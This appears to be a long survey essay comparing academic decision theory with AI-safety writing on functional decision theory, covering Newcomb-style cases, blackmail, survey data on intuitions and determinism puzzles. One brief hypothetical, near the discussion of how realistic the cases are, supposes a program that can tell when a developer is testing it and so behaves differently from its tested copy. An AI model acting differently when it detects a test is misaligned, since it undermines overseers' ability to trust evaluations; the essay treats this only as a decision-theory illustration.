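MacAskill and Schwarz often use intuitions as evidence. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* lists FDT's "bizarre recommendations" first among the problems that MacAskill considers fatal to the theory in its current form. Schwarz calls FDT's advice on blackmail, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the transparent boxes "insane". AI-safety writers argue the same way against academic theories. Yudkowsky and Soares offer XOR blackmail as a case that EDT gets wrong, and the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* calls academic decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem. The post then ranks the branches of philosophy by how far two-boxers outnumber one-boxers in each, using answers to Newcomb's problem to judge philosophers as well as their theories.

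Philosophers also use intuitions against CDT. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of an essay collection with the same title, describes a case called Frustrating Boxes. An agent may take one of two opaque boxes, A and B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in B if he expected her to take A, and in A if he expected her to take B. If he expected her to take the envelope, he tossed a coin to choose the box. An agent who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box values each box at $50, so CDT forbids the envelope. Yet people who take a box nearly always get nothing. Spencer reports a strong intuition that only the envelope is rational. Two-boxers cannot dismiss this intuition by saying that the winners had better opportunities, because everyone in this case has $100 within reach. Joyce, a contributor to the book, nevertheless tries to resist it. The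 dialogue *Newcomb University* uses ridicule instead, through a character named Causey who habitually sticks fingers into devices that look like electrical outlets.

In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Paul Horwich argues that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute between CDT and EDT, because the two theories recommend the same choices in normal circumstances. He prefers to weigh general considerations, and he rejects CDT partly because it is the more complex theory.

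MacAskill also appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of her situation and of each act's outcome to take the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. Commenters weighed the principle against other cases. Several pointed out that, under it, Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay once he is in the city. One, who worked at MIRI, imagined a predictor who offers to bet $2 against the agent's $1 on a fair coin. Either player can refuse to pay after losing, but the predictor pays only if it predicts that the agent would have paid. An agent who has lost the toss is certain of everything that matters, so under the principle she should keep her dollar. An agent who follows the principle therefore never collects when she wins, and misses a bet that would be worth 50 cents on average if she were willing to pay.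 MacAskill could answer, as he does elsewhere, that it is good to be a person who pays and still wrong to pay. Another commenter said that FDT's supporters know they are rejecting foundational principles and "really do think those principles might be wrong".

Demski gives the clearest example of using intuitions as specifications. MacAskill had objected that FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor considers only whether the agent is Scottish or English, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. Demski partly shares this worry, and is happy to treat such cases as "extra requirements for the behavior of logical counterfactuals", the suppositions about a function's output that FDT needs. He plans to get one-boxing right with a strong predictor first, then look for ways to extend that result. To show how an extension might work, he describes a Scottish agent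 who two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10 percent of Scots read as children. When she imagines one-boxing, perhaps she should imagine those Scots one-boxing too, which might or might not be enough to change the prediction.

However, Demski is not sure he wants this requirement, and other commenters thought two-boxing was obviously right when the predictor looks only at nationality. This is a weakness of using intuitions as specifications, because a designer who can add a requirement after one bad verdict and drop it after another is never refuted. The method is a real test only if the designer says in advance which verdicts are not negotiable, and if a single theory eventually delivers them all.

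Degrees of dependence would also help address another of MacAskill's intuitions. He imagines a physical process that influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box, and that becomes more like a predictor in tiny steps. At some step FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and he finds it very implausible that such a small change could matter. The commenter from MIRI answered that a traveler comparing two hotels also switches suddenly as one hotel's price gradually rises. But the traveler switches when the prices are equal, so it hardly matters which hotel she picks. If a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, FDT's recommendation changes at a point where almost $1,000,000 is at stake. The hotel comparison works only if the dependence grows gradually.

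Academic philosophers also specify the behavior they want from an agent. Schwarz wants an agent that refuses blackmail and cooperates with its twin, and he gets one by giving pride and concern for others to an agent that follows causal decision theory.

### Odds and selfishness

In MacAskill's case Bomb, an agent must either pay $100 for an empty box or take a free box containing a bomb that will burn her to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there after simulating her and concluding that she would pay. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and FDT tells the agent to take the box with the bomb.

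MacAskill treats this verdict as a refutation, calling it much more implausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT. Demski replies with his rule that a decision problem must come with a construction, which here is that the predictor simulates people and arranges the boxes. If a trillion trillion people who would take the free box face this problem, about one of them burns and the rest save $100. The odds are therefore part of the problem, and Demski thinks one may insist on using them. The rule also implies that some problems cannot arise for some agents. For example, if the predictor never erred, nobody who would take the free box could find a bomb in it. Demski counts it in a theory's favor if following the theory makes a bad situation impossible.

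The rule is fair for someone running an experiment, who has to put people into the situation somehow. It is less clear that it applies to someone proposing a criterion of rightness, because a person can be in a situation without knowing how she got there and still have to act.

Other commenters questioned the intuition itself. One had the opposite intuition and would take the bomb. Another said that people handle tiny risks of horrible outcomes badly, since many would refuse $100 to press a button with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. This commenter proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. A fine isn't horrible, but the disagreement remains, because the agent would still be accepting a $1,000 loss that she could avoid for $100.

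Wei Dai made a larger concession. He first asked what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, then a real agent who does see one knows the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT itself recommends paying. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she is selfish, caring only about whoever is having her present experience. If she is the simulation, she will end as soon as she chooses, so the choice makes no difference to her. But if she is real, the free box kills her, so she should pay.

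UDT cannot give this answer. It assigns utilities to complete histories of the world without marking which person is "me", so it makes an agent care about its copies. Dai thinks humans plausibly have selfish values, in which case the intuition may be right for them and UDT wrong. But he sees no sense in building such values into an AI, so in this respect UDT still seems fine as an account of how AIs should decide. Another commenter objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to the free box before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she had never made that commitment. He did not know how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were wrong.

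His explanation works only if the agent might be a simulation. Another commenter noted that a predictor might not need to run such a simulation, unless every sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious.

### Arguing without neutral premises

Schwarz admits that his intuition about blackmail is not much of an objection to FDT. He thinks a victim would be insane not to pay $1 to escape ruin, while Yudkowsky and Soares think she would be irrational to pay. Neither side can prove its judgment "from neutral premises". He then turns to measures of success, but people who disagree about the case also disagree about which measure is relevant.

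Each side can still try to explain away the other's intuitions. Schwarz, for example, suggests that refusing blackmail may seem sensible only to readers who imagine that the victim has some pride. On the other side, a LessWrong user called dxu argued that Schwarz assumes the person reading the letter is the real victim, although she might equally be a hypothetical one whose response determines whether the blackmailer sends any letter. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He roughly understood dxu's point but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

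Schwarz himself prefers general arguments. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if the standard theories rested on "brute intuitions" about cases, when representation theorems also support those theories. He asks which of CDT's axioms they reject. An answer would show where the disagreement lies, though each side would still need a reason to accept or reject the axiom. Appeals to simplicity do not settle the matter either, since Horwich uses simplicity to argue for EDT and Bensinger uses it to argue for UDT. Greene asks for success that carries over from one kind of problem to others, and concludes that the money EDT's followers win in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate their theory.

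An argument can change someone's mind if that person accepts its premises, even if the premises aren't neutral. For instance, someone who thinks that the hitchhiker should pay his driver and that the victim should pay her blackmailer has to find a relevant difference between the cases or give up one of the verdicts. On Gauthier's later theory, the relevant difference is whether the agent's plan has left her better off. But someone who shares Schwarz's intuitions about both cases, or Yudkowsky's, feels no such pressure.

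### What people answer

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. There are now many surveys on the problem. The LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* gives figures from the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers and a 2012 survey of LessWrong users. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the 2020 totals. *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a video by Yost and Mebius for the science channel Veritasium, reports a poll of the channel's audience and an earlier one by the *Guardian*. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two new experiments and reviews older studies.

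| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theory specialists, 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% |
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
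| *Guardian* readers, 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Veritasium's audience | over 24,000 | about 67% | about 33% |
| Non-philosophers, first experiment | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Non-philosophers, second experiment | 92 | 34% | 66% |

The two PhilPapers surveys are hard to compare. The 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the case, while the 2020 percentages leave out 714 such people. Among specialists who chose a side, about 70 percent took two boxes in 2009 and 78 percent in 2020. The later survey also covered more departments. Its respondents from departments like those surveyed in 2009 included only 22 specialists, 16 of them two-boxers and 5 one-boxers, so most of the difference would disappear if one or two of them had answered differently.

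The gap between the communities is far too large to be an accident of this sort. Of the LessWrong users who chose a side, 90 percent took one box, and in a separate poll on the site most respondents were at least 99 percent confident in that answer. But almost every post about decision theory there had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. Philosophy students start out evenly divided, while specialists lean heavily toward two boxes, perhaps because of what they learn or because of who goes on to specialize. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which summarizes polls collected by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, notes that LessWrong may likewise persuade people to one-box or attract people who would do so anyway. An intuition that feels immediate to a member of either community may therefore owe a lot to what that person has read.

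The experiments show how much people's choices depend on how the problem is presented. In both, a contestant on a game show could take or refuse $1,000 after a machine had made its prediction. For the second experiment, the researchers added a sentence saying that the machine used information it had collected before the show. They also asked participants what they would win if the machine was wrong, as well as if it was right, and recruited them through a different website. Most participants one-boxed in the first experiment, and most two-boxed in the second. The researchers suspect that many one-boxers tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that thinking about the machine's possible mistakes weakens this habit. However, they changed three things at once and excluded more than two-thirds of the participants in each experiment, mostly for failing to follow the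 instructions or answer the comprehension questions correctly.

The two-boxers in these experiments also don't seem to reason as causal decision theorists do. Joyce says a two-boxer can be right to take both boxes and still wish to learn that she took only one, since that would mean she was probably rich. In the second experiment, only 5 of the 61 two-boxers said they would prefer to learn that they had refused the $1,000.

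Surveys can test claims about why people disagree, though they can't show which answer is correct. Some people think the two communities differ because academics identify with their bodies and LessWrong's writers with their algorithms. In the 2020 survey, 67 percent of 18 decision theory specialists accepted a psychological view of personal identity, compared with 44 percent of philosophers in general. This counts somewhat against the explanation, unless the specialists have failed to see what their view implies.

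### How realistic the cases are

In an abstract in the DECISION-AI program, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argues that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often handle them by changing another part of the problem's description. For example, CDT may recommend that the hitchhiker pay if the description gives him the integrity that Schwarz finds in real people. Schwarz doubts that Newcomb's problem ever arises in practice, but he grants that problems structured like blackmail or the prisoner's dilemma probably come up a lot, and did throughout human evolution.

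Other philosophers find real examples. Spencer suggests that Newcomb problems may arise in monetary policy and in elections, where a voter might expect people who think like her to vote like her, even though her vote does not cause theirs. In the book he reviews, Robert Grafstein seems to believe that the world is full of such problems, while José Luis Bermúdez argues that an ideal agent could never face one.

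Someone choosing a procedure to install has little reason to prefer one design because of a case that will never come up. Someone defending a criterion that is supposed to cover every possible choice has less reason to discount rare cases, since a single wrong verdict would refute the criterion. Even so, intuitions about strange cases deserve the least trust. The theories agree about everyday decisions, as Horwich says, so those decisions give people no practice in telling the theories apart.

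AI-safety researchers reply that the cases will not stay strange. The commenter from MIRI pointed out that people will be able to put AIs into Newcomb-like scenarios. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that researchers have already trained a language model on games resembling the twin prisoner's dilemma. One LessWrong user thought Newcomb's problem was a contrived trick to punish CDT until they began to think about AIs that could simulate people accurately.

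Suppose a developer shows a copy of a program what looks like a bank account full of money, and gives the program access to a real account only if the copy takes nothing. When the program sees the real account, it faces something like the transparent Newcomb problem, but Briggs's approach may work here too. If the program cannot tell whether it is being tested, taking the money might cause the developer to deny access to the real account, so a program that follows CDT and wants that access has an ordinary reason to leave the money alone. If the program can tell, its copy saw something different during the test, so the copy's behavior is a much poorer guide to what the program will do now.

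A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent is harder to redescribe. Each copy may know that it is not in a test, that the other is running the same code on the same input, and that it has no causal influence over the other. CDT still recommends defecting, and FDT recommends cooperating. Demski suspects that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself would more easily infer that it controls its opponent than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. If so, the robot would find cooperation obvious, but a causal decision theorist would say that it had mistaken a correlation for a cause.

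## Whether AI-safety writing misdescribes causal decision theory

In his referee report on the FDT paper, Schwarz complained that it misunderstood how causal decision theorists reason. He listed several mistakes about CDT and EDT, as well as missing citations. The mistakes matter because Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why followers of these theories earn less, and their explanation is that the hypothetical situations these agents consult are "malformed". If causal decision theorists don't consult such situations, that explanation is wrong, whether or not earning less counts against their theory.

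### Imagining the impossible

Two-boxers argue that, with the prediction held fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that arguing this way means imagining the agent's act changing "while holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function". They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 when it adds 6288 and 1048, although the sum is still 7336.

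Schwarz questions this claim. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he pictures a person whose decision function outputs one-boxing, rather than a person who fully controls her behavior and takes one box even though her function outputs two-boxing.

The phrase "the agent's decision function" is ambiguous. It can mean a particular mathematical function, f, which outputs "two boxes" for this problem and could not have output anything else. It can also mean whatever function the agent happens to embody. A causal decision theorist can suppose that the agent takes one box, and therefore does not embody f on this occasion, without supposing that f changes. Similarly, one can suppose that a calculator shows 3159 because it is broken. This is contradictory only if one also supposes that the calculator is working properly.

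Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a general formula that supports Schwarz. It covers the theories of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Joyce, as well as Jeffrey's EDT:

EU(a) = Σ P_a(w) × U(w)

Each w is a possible world, a complete way things could have been, and P_a is the agent's probability function once she supposes that she does a. The theories differ in how they get from her actual probabilities to P_a, but in all of them it is an ordinary probability function over possible worlds that assigns a probability of 1 to a. Contradictory situations are not among the worlds, so they get no weight. Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence therefore misdescribes these theories.

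They have a better case when the predictor is perfect. Carl, their imaginary follower of CDT, leaves with $1,000 and says that he would have left with nothing if he had taken one box. That would require the predictor to have erred, so his story contradicts what he knows about the predictor, though it is consistent in itself. With the usual predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, he is only describing an unlikely event.

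### Pearl's version of the theory

Yudkowsky and Soares state causal decision theory (CDT) with Judea Pearl's diagrams, which they call "perhaps the most complete account" of how to represent causal structure. Schwarz replies that Pearl's theory is comparatively sketchy and that Yudkowsky and Soares ignore almost all the detailed formulations of CDT.

"Ignore" is too strong for the 2017 paper. Yudkowsky and Soares take their general formula from Gibbard and Harper and rely on Joyce's representation theorem. They also work through Joyce's procedure for Death in Damascus, a problem in which Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in and will be waiting there. If leaving Damascus costs $1,000 and surviving is worth $1,000,000, the procedure ends with the man 50.05 percent confident that he will stay. They add in a footnote that their conclusions hold for any version of CDT that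 treats the act and the prediction as causally independent.

The footnote is right about what CDT recommends, since Lewis's formula favors two boxes just as Pearl's does. But it does not cover the claim about what a follower of CDT imagines, and the choice of version could matter there. In Pearl's method, setting the act to "one box" cuts its link to the agent's predisposition, so the altered diagram can combine a one-boxing act with a two-boxing predisposition. This combination is a little like the broken calculator, but it isn't a contradiction, because once the link is cut, nothing in the diagram requires the predisposition to produce the act.

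A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* thought that philosophers cause confusion by treating mathematically different formulations of CDT as facets of one concept. The commenter wanted people to keep them strictly apart. This is good advice, but it favors Schwarz, since a fault in Pearl's version would then not count against Lewis's until somebody had found it there too.

### Whether everyone agrees that both theories fail

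Schwarz also denies that philosophers commonly agree that CDT and EDT are both faulty. Yudkowsky and Soares do not quite claim that such agreement exists. They open the 2017 paper by noting substantial disagreement about which theory is better. They then point out that each theory earns less than the other in some well-known dilemmas, which they say "calls into question the suitability of both theories". A defender of either theory would deny that earning less in these dilemmas makes a theory unsuitable.

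Other writing from MIRI went further. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced a companion paper by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein. The abstract said that CDT and EDT "both face fatal counterexamples". The abstract no longer included the word "fatal" when a philosophy journal published the paper as Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

Philosophers dispute the counterexamples too. One of these cases extends Death in Damascus by letting the man pay $1 to choose his city with a truly random coin, which even Death cannot predict. The coin would give him a 50 percent chance of surviving. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the philosopher Arif Ahmed with similar concerns, say that a follower of CDT will decline it. He treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so he acts as if he already had at least an even chance of surviving. They call this "wildly irrational".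 Schwarz knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he considers a problem. Lu's dissertation-length *On Dicing with Death* defends CDT against Ahmed's version. Schwarz also thinks that Ahmed and Huw Price have replied convincingly to the medical cases against EDT. He is right that there is no consensus, but the fact that both theories have defenders doesn't show that either is correct.

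### Acts that an agent is certain to perform

Yudkowsky and Soares describe Eve, a follower of EDT who can take either $1 or $100. They write that if she is certain she will take the $1, she "literally cannot imagine taking $100", so she takes the $1. This is because EDT's formula normally divides by the probability of the act, and the probability that Eve takes the $100 is zero.

Schwarz sees two assumptions here: that the expected utility of taking $100 is undefined, and that any number is greater than an undefined one. He says that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued against the first, and that he doesn't know why anyone would believe the second. The text of the FDT paper supports his reading. Below their formula for EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares add an extra rule that "if an action a has probability 0 then it is not considered". The formula alone gives no value for taking $100,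 so Eve can't use it to choose.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the same rule elsewhere. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells proposed ways for a follower of EDT to take her knowledge of her own choice into account. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret these proposals as pushing the probability of one-boxing down to zero, which makes Eve take both boxes. They also say that the only way to stop Eve from paying in XOR blackmail is to bring her probability of paying to zero. Without the extra rule, the formula would give Eve no advice in either case.

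They do have an argument that avoids zero probabilities. Suppose there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make Eve do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, after which she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has struck her and that she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1. But this requires Eve to start with the strange belief that, if she takes the $100, the probability of a ray is above about 10 percent. If she began with an open mind about what she would do, she would think a ray very unlikely and take the $100. The example shows that EDT's advice can depend on what an agent already believes about her own behavior, but not that EDT requires whatever she is certain to do.

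### Functional decision theory as a kind of causal decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares take a formula from Gibbard and Harper that uses the probability of each outcome in the hypothetical situation where the agent performs the act. They say that CDT and FDT differ only over how to construct that situation. When Carl has taken both boxes, they contrast his answer with "what we know would have happened if Carl had one-boxed", which is that he would have found the box full.

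Schwarz points out that, on this description, FDT is a special case of CDT. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce all agree that an act's expected utility depends on what would be the case if the agent performed it. Yudkowsky and Soares would be accepting this and adding an unusual claim about what would be the case. "Causal" would then be a poor name for the theory they all share, a point Schwarz credits to John Collins. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly noted that causation runs one way, but "if I took one box, my simulation would too" and "if my simulation took one box, I would too" can both be true. The commenter suggested that Brian Hedden's counterfactual decision theory might therefore be a version of FDT.

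Schwarz thinks that the unusual claim needs an argument. Suppose that the boxes are transparent and the million is missing. The predictor has been wrong before, and nothing the agent does can affect what is in the box. In ordinary English, if she took only the empty box, she would get nothing. The fact that one-boxers usually get rich is no objection, because the question is what this sentence means. Schwarz allows one exception, which he credits to Terry Horgan. If the predictor is highly reliable, people can also understand the sentence in a "backtracking" sense, reasoning from the choice back to what the predictor must have foreseen. In that sense, the agent would get a million.

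The blackmail case shows that FDT is not a special case of CDT, or a version of any other theory that evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it. Take the blackmailer who wrongly threatens 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse to pay. A follower of FDT who has received his letter evaluates refusing by supposing that her decision function outputs "refuse". In the situation she then imagines, she almost certainly receives no letter and has nothing to refuse. In Elga's notation, every version of CDT requires P_a(a) = 1, which means that an act has probability 1 on the supposition that the agent performs it. FDT here gives the act of refusing a probability of 0.0009.

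Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to say only that FDT supposes a different output of the decision function. Their formula for FDT already does this, but the prose around it switches between supposing a different act and supposing a different output.

He also wondered why the supposition has to be mathematically impossible. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible, since such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They rejected it because the predictor would still be predicting the function she really uses. This seems too quick, because if the agent had used a different function, a predictor who studied her would have predicted something different.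 The idea does fail for a duplicate on the other side of the universe who came to use the same function independently, because he would have been the same whatever the agent was like. Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to cover such cases, which does require the impossible supposition.

### Replies from FDT's side

Defenders of FDT on LessWrong have mostly answered Schwarz's verdicts about blackmail and twins, and have said less about his list of errors. But one reader of his post made the charge of impossibility in return, arguing that the situations in which followers of FDT do badly are impossible because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never threatens someone who would refuse, so no follower of FDT could receive his letter. Schwarz answered that the predictors in his examples were all fallible. His examples are therefore possible, for the same reason that Carl's story is possible when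 the predictor is right 99 percent of the time.

In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski argued that CDT cannot avoid impossible suppositions either, because "physics is math" and suppositions about what would happen physically are therefore ultimately suppositions about mathematics. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that the universe is a mathematical structure, and Demski found it implausible that a causal decision theorist must either deny this or be unable to decide anything.

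Another commenter replied that physicists can often describe the world as a dynamical system, which has a state at each time and a rule for how the state develops. One can change the state and then let the rule run on. In a computer model of a billiard table, for example, one can move a ball at noon and restart the program. The result is well defined, and no mathematical truth has changed. The commenter admitted that such changes violate physical law. Demski agreed and said he no longer endorsed his argument.

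### When the past and the laws settle the choice

The violation of physical law causes a separate problem. If the laws of nature are deterministic, those laws and the state of the world in the distant past determine everything that happens later, including the agent's choice. Schwarz himself explains in *Decision-making under determinism* why this is awkward for CDT. An agent has no causal control over the past or the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed when comparing her options, but doing so leaves only one option.

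The disputed sentence about decision functions raises a similar difficulty. It is a fact about the past that the agent's brain came to embody f, and a fact of mathematics that f outputs "two boxes". If the brain works properly, these facts settle what she does, and she can change neither. In any scenario where she takes one box, something she cannot affect has to be different.

Philosophers disagree about what else would have been different if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, opens with a reader who might have blinked once more than she did. If she had, either the distant past or the laws of nature would have been different, although it is natural to think that both would have been the same. Lewis holds that the laws would have been different, while Dorr argues that the past would have been.

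Ahmed (2013), in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, turned this puzzle into an objection that he thinks applies to every existing formulation of CDT. In a case of this kind, a physicist is 99 percent sure that a certain deterministic theory is true. She has to endorse it or deny it, and she only wants to be right. Obviously she should endorse it. But suppose that the theory is true and that she is going to endorse it. On Lewis's view, if she had denied it, the laws would have been different, and her denial would have been right. The possibilities are:

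| What is actually the case | If she endorsed the theory | If she denied it |
|---|---|---|
| It is true and she will endorse it | Right | Right |
| It is true and she will deny it | Wrong | Wrong |
| It is false | Wrong | Right |

Denying the theory is never worse and sometimes better, so this version of CDT recommends denying it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, accept that CDT as it stands gives this advice even about Newtonian physics, however confident the agent is in it. They blame the usual way of judging what would have happened, not CDT itself.

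Dorr's view gives the right answer here, but it gives up some of what motivates CDT. Elga proves that every theory covered by his general formula has a similar drawback. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is probably true. In one problem, she raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny it, and cares only about being right. In another, she very much wants H, a claim about the state of the world at the start of 1900, to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. H and D together entail that she raises her hand. This is like Newcomb's problem with the state of the world in 1900 in the predictor's place, so a two-boxer will say that she should keep her hand down.

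Four probabilities are enough for the proof:

- p is the probability that H and D are both true, supposing that she raises her hand.
- q is the probability that H is true and D false, on the same supposition.
- r is the probability that H is true and D false, supposing that she keeps her hand down.
- s is the probability that both are false, supposing that she keeps her hand down.

If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true as well, so her chance of being right is p. If she keeps her hand down, H and D cannot both be true, so her chance of being right is r + s, and the probability of H is r. To get the right answer in the first problem, a theory needs:

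p > r + s

In the second problem, keeping her hand down has to be best however little she cares about it compared with H. Supposing that she raises her hand must therefore not make H any more likely:

p + q ≤ r

Since no probability is negative, the first condition requires p to be greater than r, and the second rules this out. EDT meets only the first. A causal decision theorist who wants both answers needs a different form of theory.

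Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose one, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory. The agent ignores any outcome that she knows she could bring about only by breaking a law of nature, and then calculates as CDT tells her to. They apply it to a choice between two bets on a claim, P, about the past and the laws:

| | P is true, so she is bound to take Bet 2 | P is false, so she is bound to take Bet 1 |
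|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $1 |
| Bet 2 | $2 | −$10 |

Ordinary CDT favors Bet 1, which pays more in both columns. But the agent cannot win or lose the $10 without breaking a law. The only payoffs still possible are $1 from Bet 1 and $2 from Bet 2, so she should take Bet 2.

What CDT recommends depends on how P is worded. In the draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, P is the claim that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. Schwarz objects to wording of this kind in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, because the agent arguably controls whether such a claim is true. By taking Bet 1, she makes it false that anything caused her to take Bet 2, so CDT would recommend Bet 2 after all. If P instead describes only the physical state of the world long ago, she has no control over it. But then the case looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, and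 he is inclined to take Bet 1. He finds the bet on the laws much harder to dismiss and calls it "the real challenge".

Sobel and Joyce have argued that cases of this kind are not real decisions, so CDT cannot get them wrong. Sobel argues that the agent cannot consistently think both acts are open to her. Sandgren and Williamson reply that if this were a good reason, nobody who believed in determinism would ever face a decision. Joyce's version is more careful because it excludes only problems whose payoffs depend on facts that settle the choice. Sandgren and Williamson answer it with another pair of bets. Bet 1 loses $100 in one deterministic scenario and wins $200 in another, while Bet 2 pays nothing in either. Barbara is almost certain of the first scenario and Ian of the second, and it seems clear that they should choose differently.

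Other philosophers have kept looking for a solution. Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) offers a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* (2023) makes the choice between CDT and EDT depend on whether the agent thinks facts beyond her influence determine what she does. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024), McNamara still describes the problem as a source of "full-blown counterexamples" to the classic version of CDT.

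This debate partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because some philosophers do use impossible situations to rescue CDT. Schwarz once suggested treating the past and the laws as a fixed state and assigning it an outcome for each act, even though the state rules out one of the acts. He worried that the outcomes could then be contradictory, and asked how anyone could assign a utility to them. Williamson and Sandgren developed a similar proposal. Schwarz now prefers to say that the required supposition is undefined in such cases and CDT gives no advice. This is uncomfortably close to what he says about FDT, but the gap in CDT affects a few peculiar bets, while FDT relies on its supposition in every decision.

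Bentham's Bulldog goes too far in the other direction when he claims that CDT never has to consider a case in which the initial conditions determine one act and the agent does another. On Lewis's view, a follower of CDT in a deterministic world considers something very like this whenever she thinks about an act she will not perform. In the case she considers, the initial conditions are the ones that actually lead to her choice, but the laws are different, so she chooses differently. This situation is possible, so it doesn't vindicate the disputed sentence, but it does cause the trouble with the physicist.

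Selective Causal Decision Theory even seems to agree with FDT about Death in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares set their version in a deterministic world, where Death makes perfect predictions from past states. The man knows that he could escape only by breaking a law of nature, so on this theory he should ignore the outcomes in which he escapes. He dies in either city, and he saves $1,000 by staying. By the same reasoning, an agent in Newcomb's problem should take one box if the predictor works the same way. Solomon doubts, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, that Sandgren and Williamson can still recommend two-boxing in every Newcomb problem, which was the original point of CDT.

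### A misreading of functional decision theory

Critics of FDT also make mistakes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill aimed his sandwich example at both FDT and prior-optimality. He read the FDT paper as implying that the woman should eat avocado because she used to expect to prefer it. But Demski's answer, that a policy can respond to what she learns, also applies to the formula in that paper. The formula selects the best output for the function to have given the input "hummus tastes better". That output doesn't affect what she eats if avocado tastes better, so FDT recommends hummus, contrary to MacAskill's description.

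The mistake is understandable, because Yudkowsky and Soares write that Fiona, their follower of FDT, "does not react to observations by conditioning her distribution", which can easily sound as if she ignores what she sees. They explain that she responds to evidence by changing which output she considers. Even the MIRI commenter who defended FDT against MacAskill said that the older word "updatelessness" had misled them for a while, because it sounded like advice to take no input from one's surroundings. Correcting the mistake does not affect MacAskill's main example, Bomb, in which FDT does recommend the box with the bomb in it.

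## Idealized reasoners and reasoners that are part of the world

A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) has to suppose that her decision function gives an answer it does not give. The usual models of rational choice do not allow this, because they describe agents who are certain of every mathematical fact, including facts about the functions they run. AI-safety decision theorists think these models leave out something essential about real agents. A philosopher can reply that the simplification is deliberate, since a theory of rational choice may describe better reasoners than any that exist.

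### What the standard models assume

Most current models derive from Leonard Savage's book of 1954 and Richard Jeffrey's of 1965. Savage's agent chooses among acts, each of which leads to a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. Jeffrey's agent assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, including propositions about what she herself does. Both models assume that:

- the agent is certain of every logical truth, a property called logical omniscience;
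- she can carry out any calculation at no cost;
- somebody has already given her a list of the acts she can choose from.

Logical omniscience follows from the laws of probability. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of mathematics, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An agent who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

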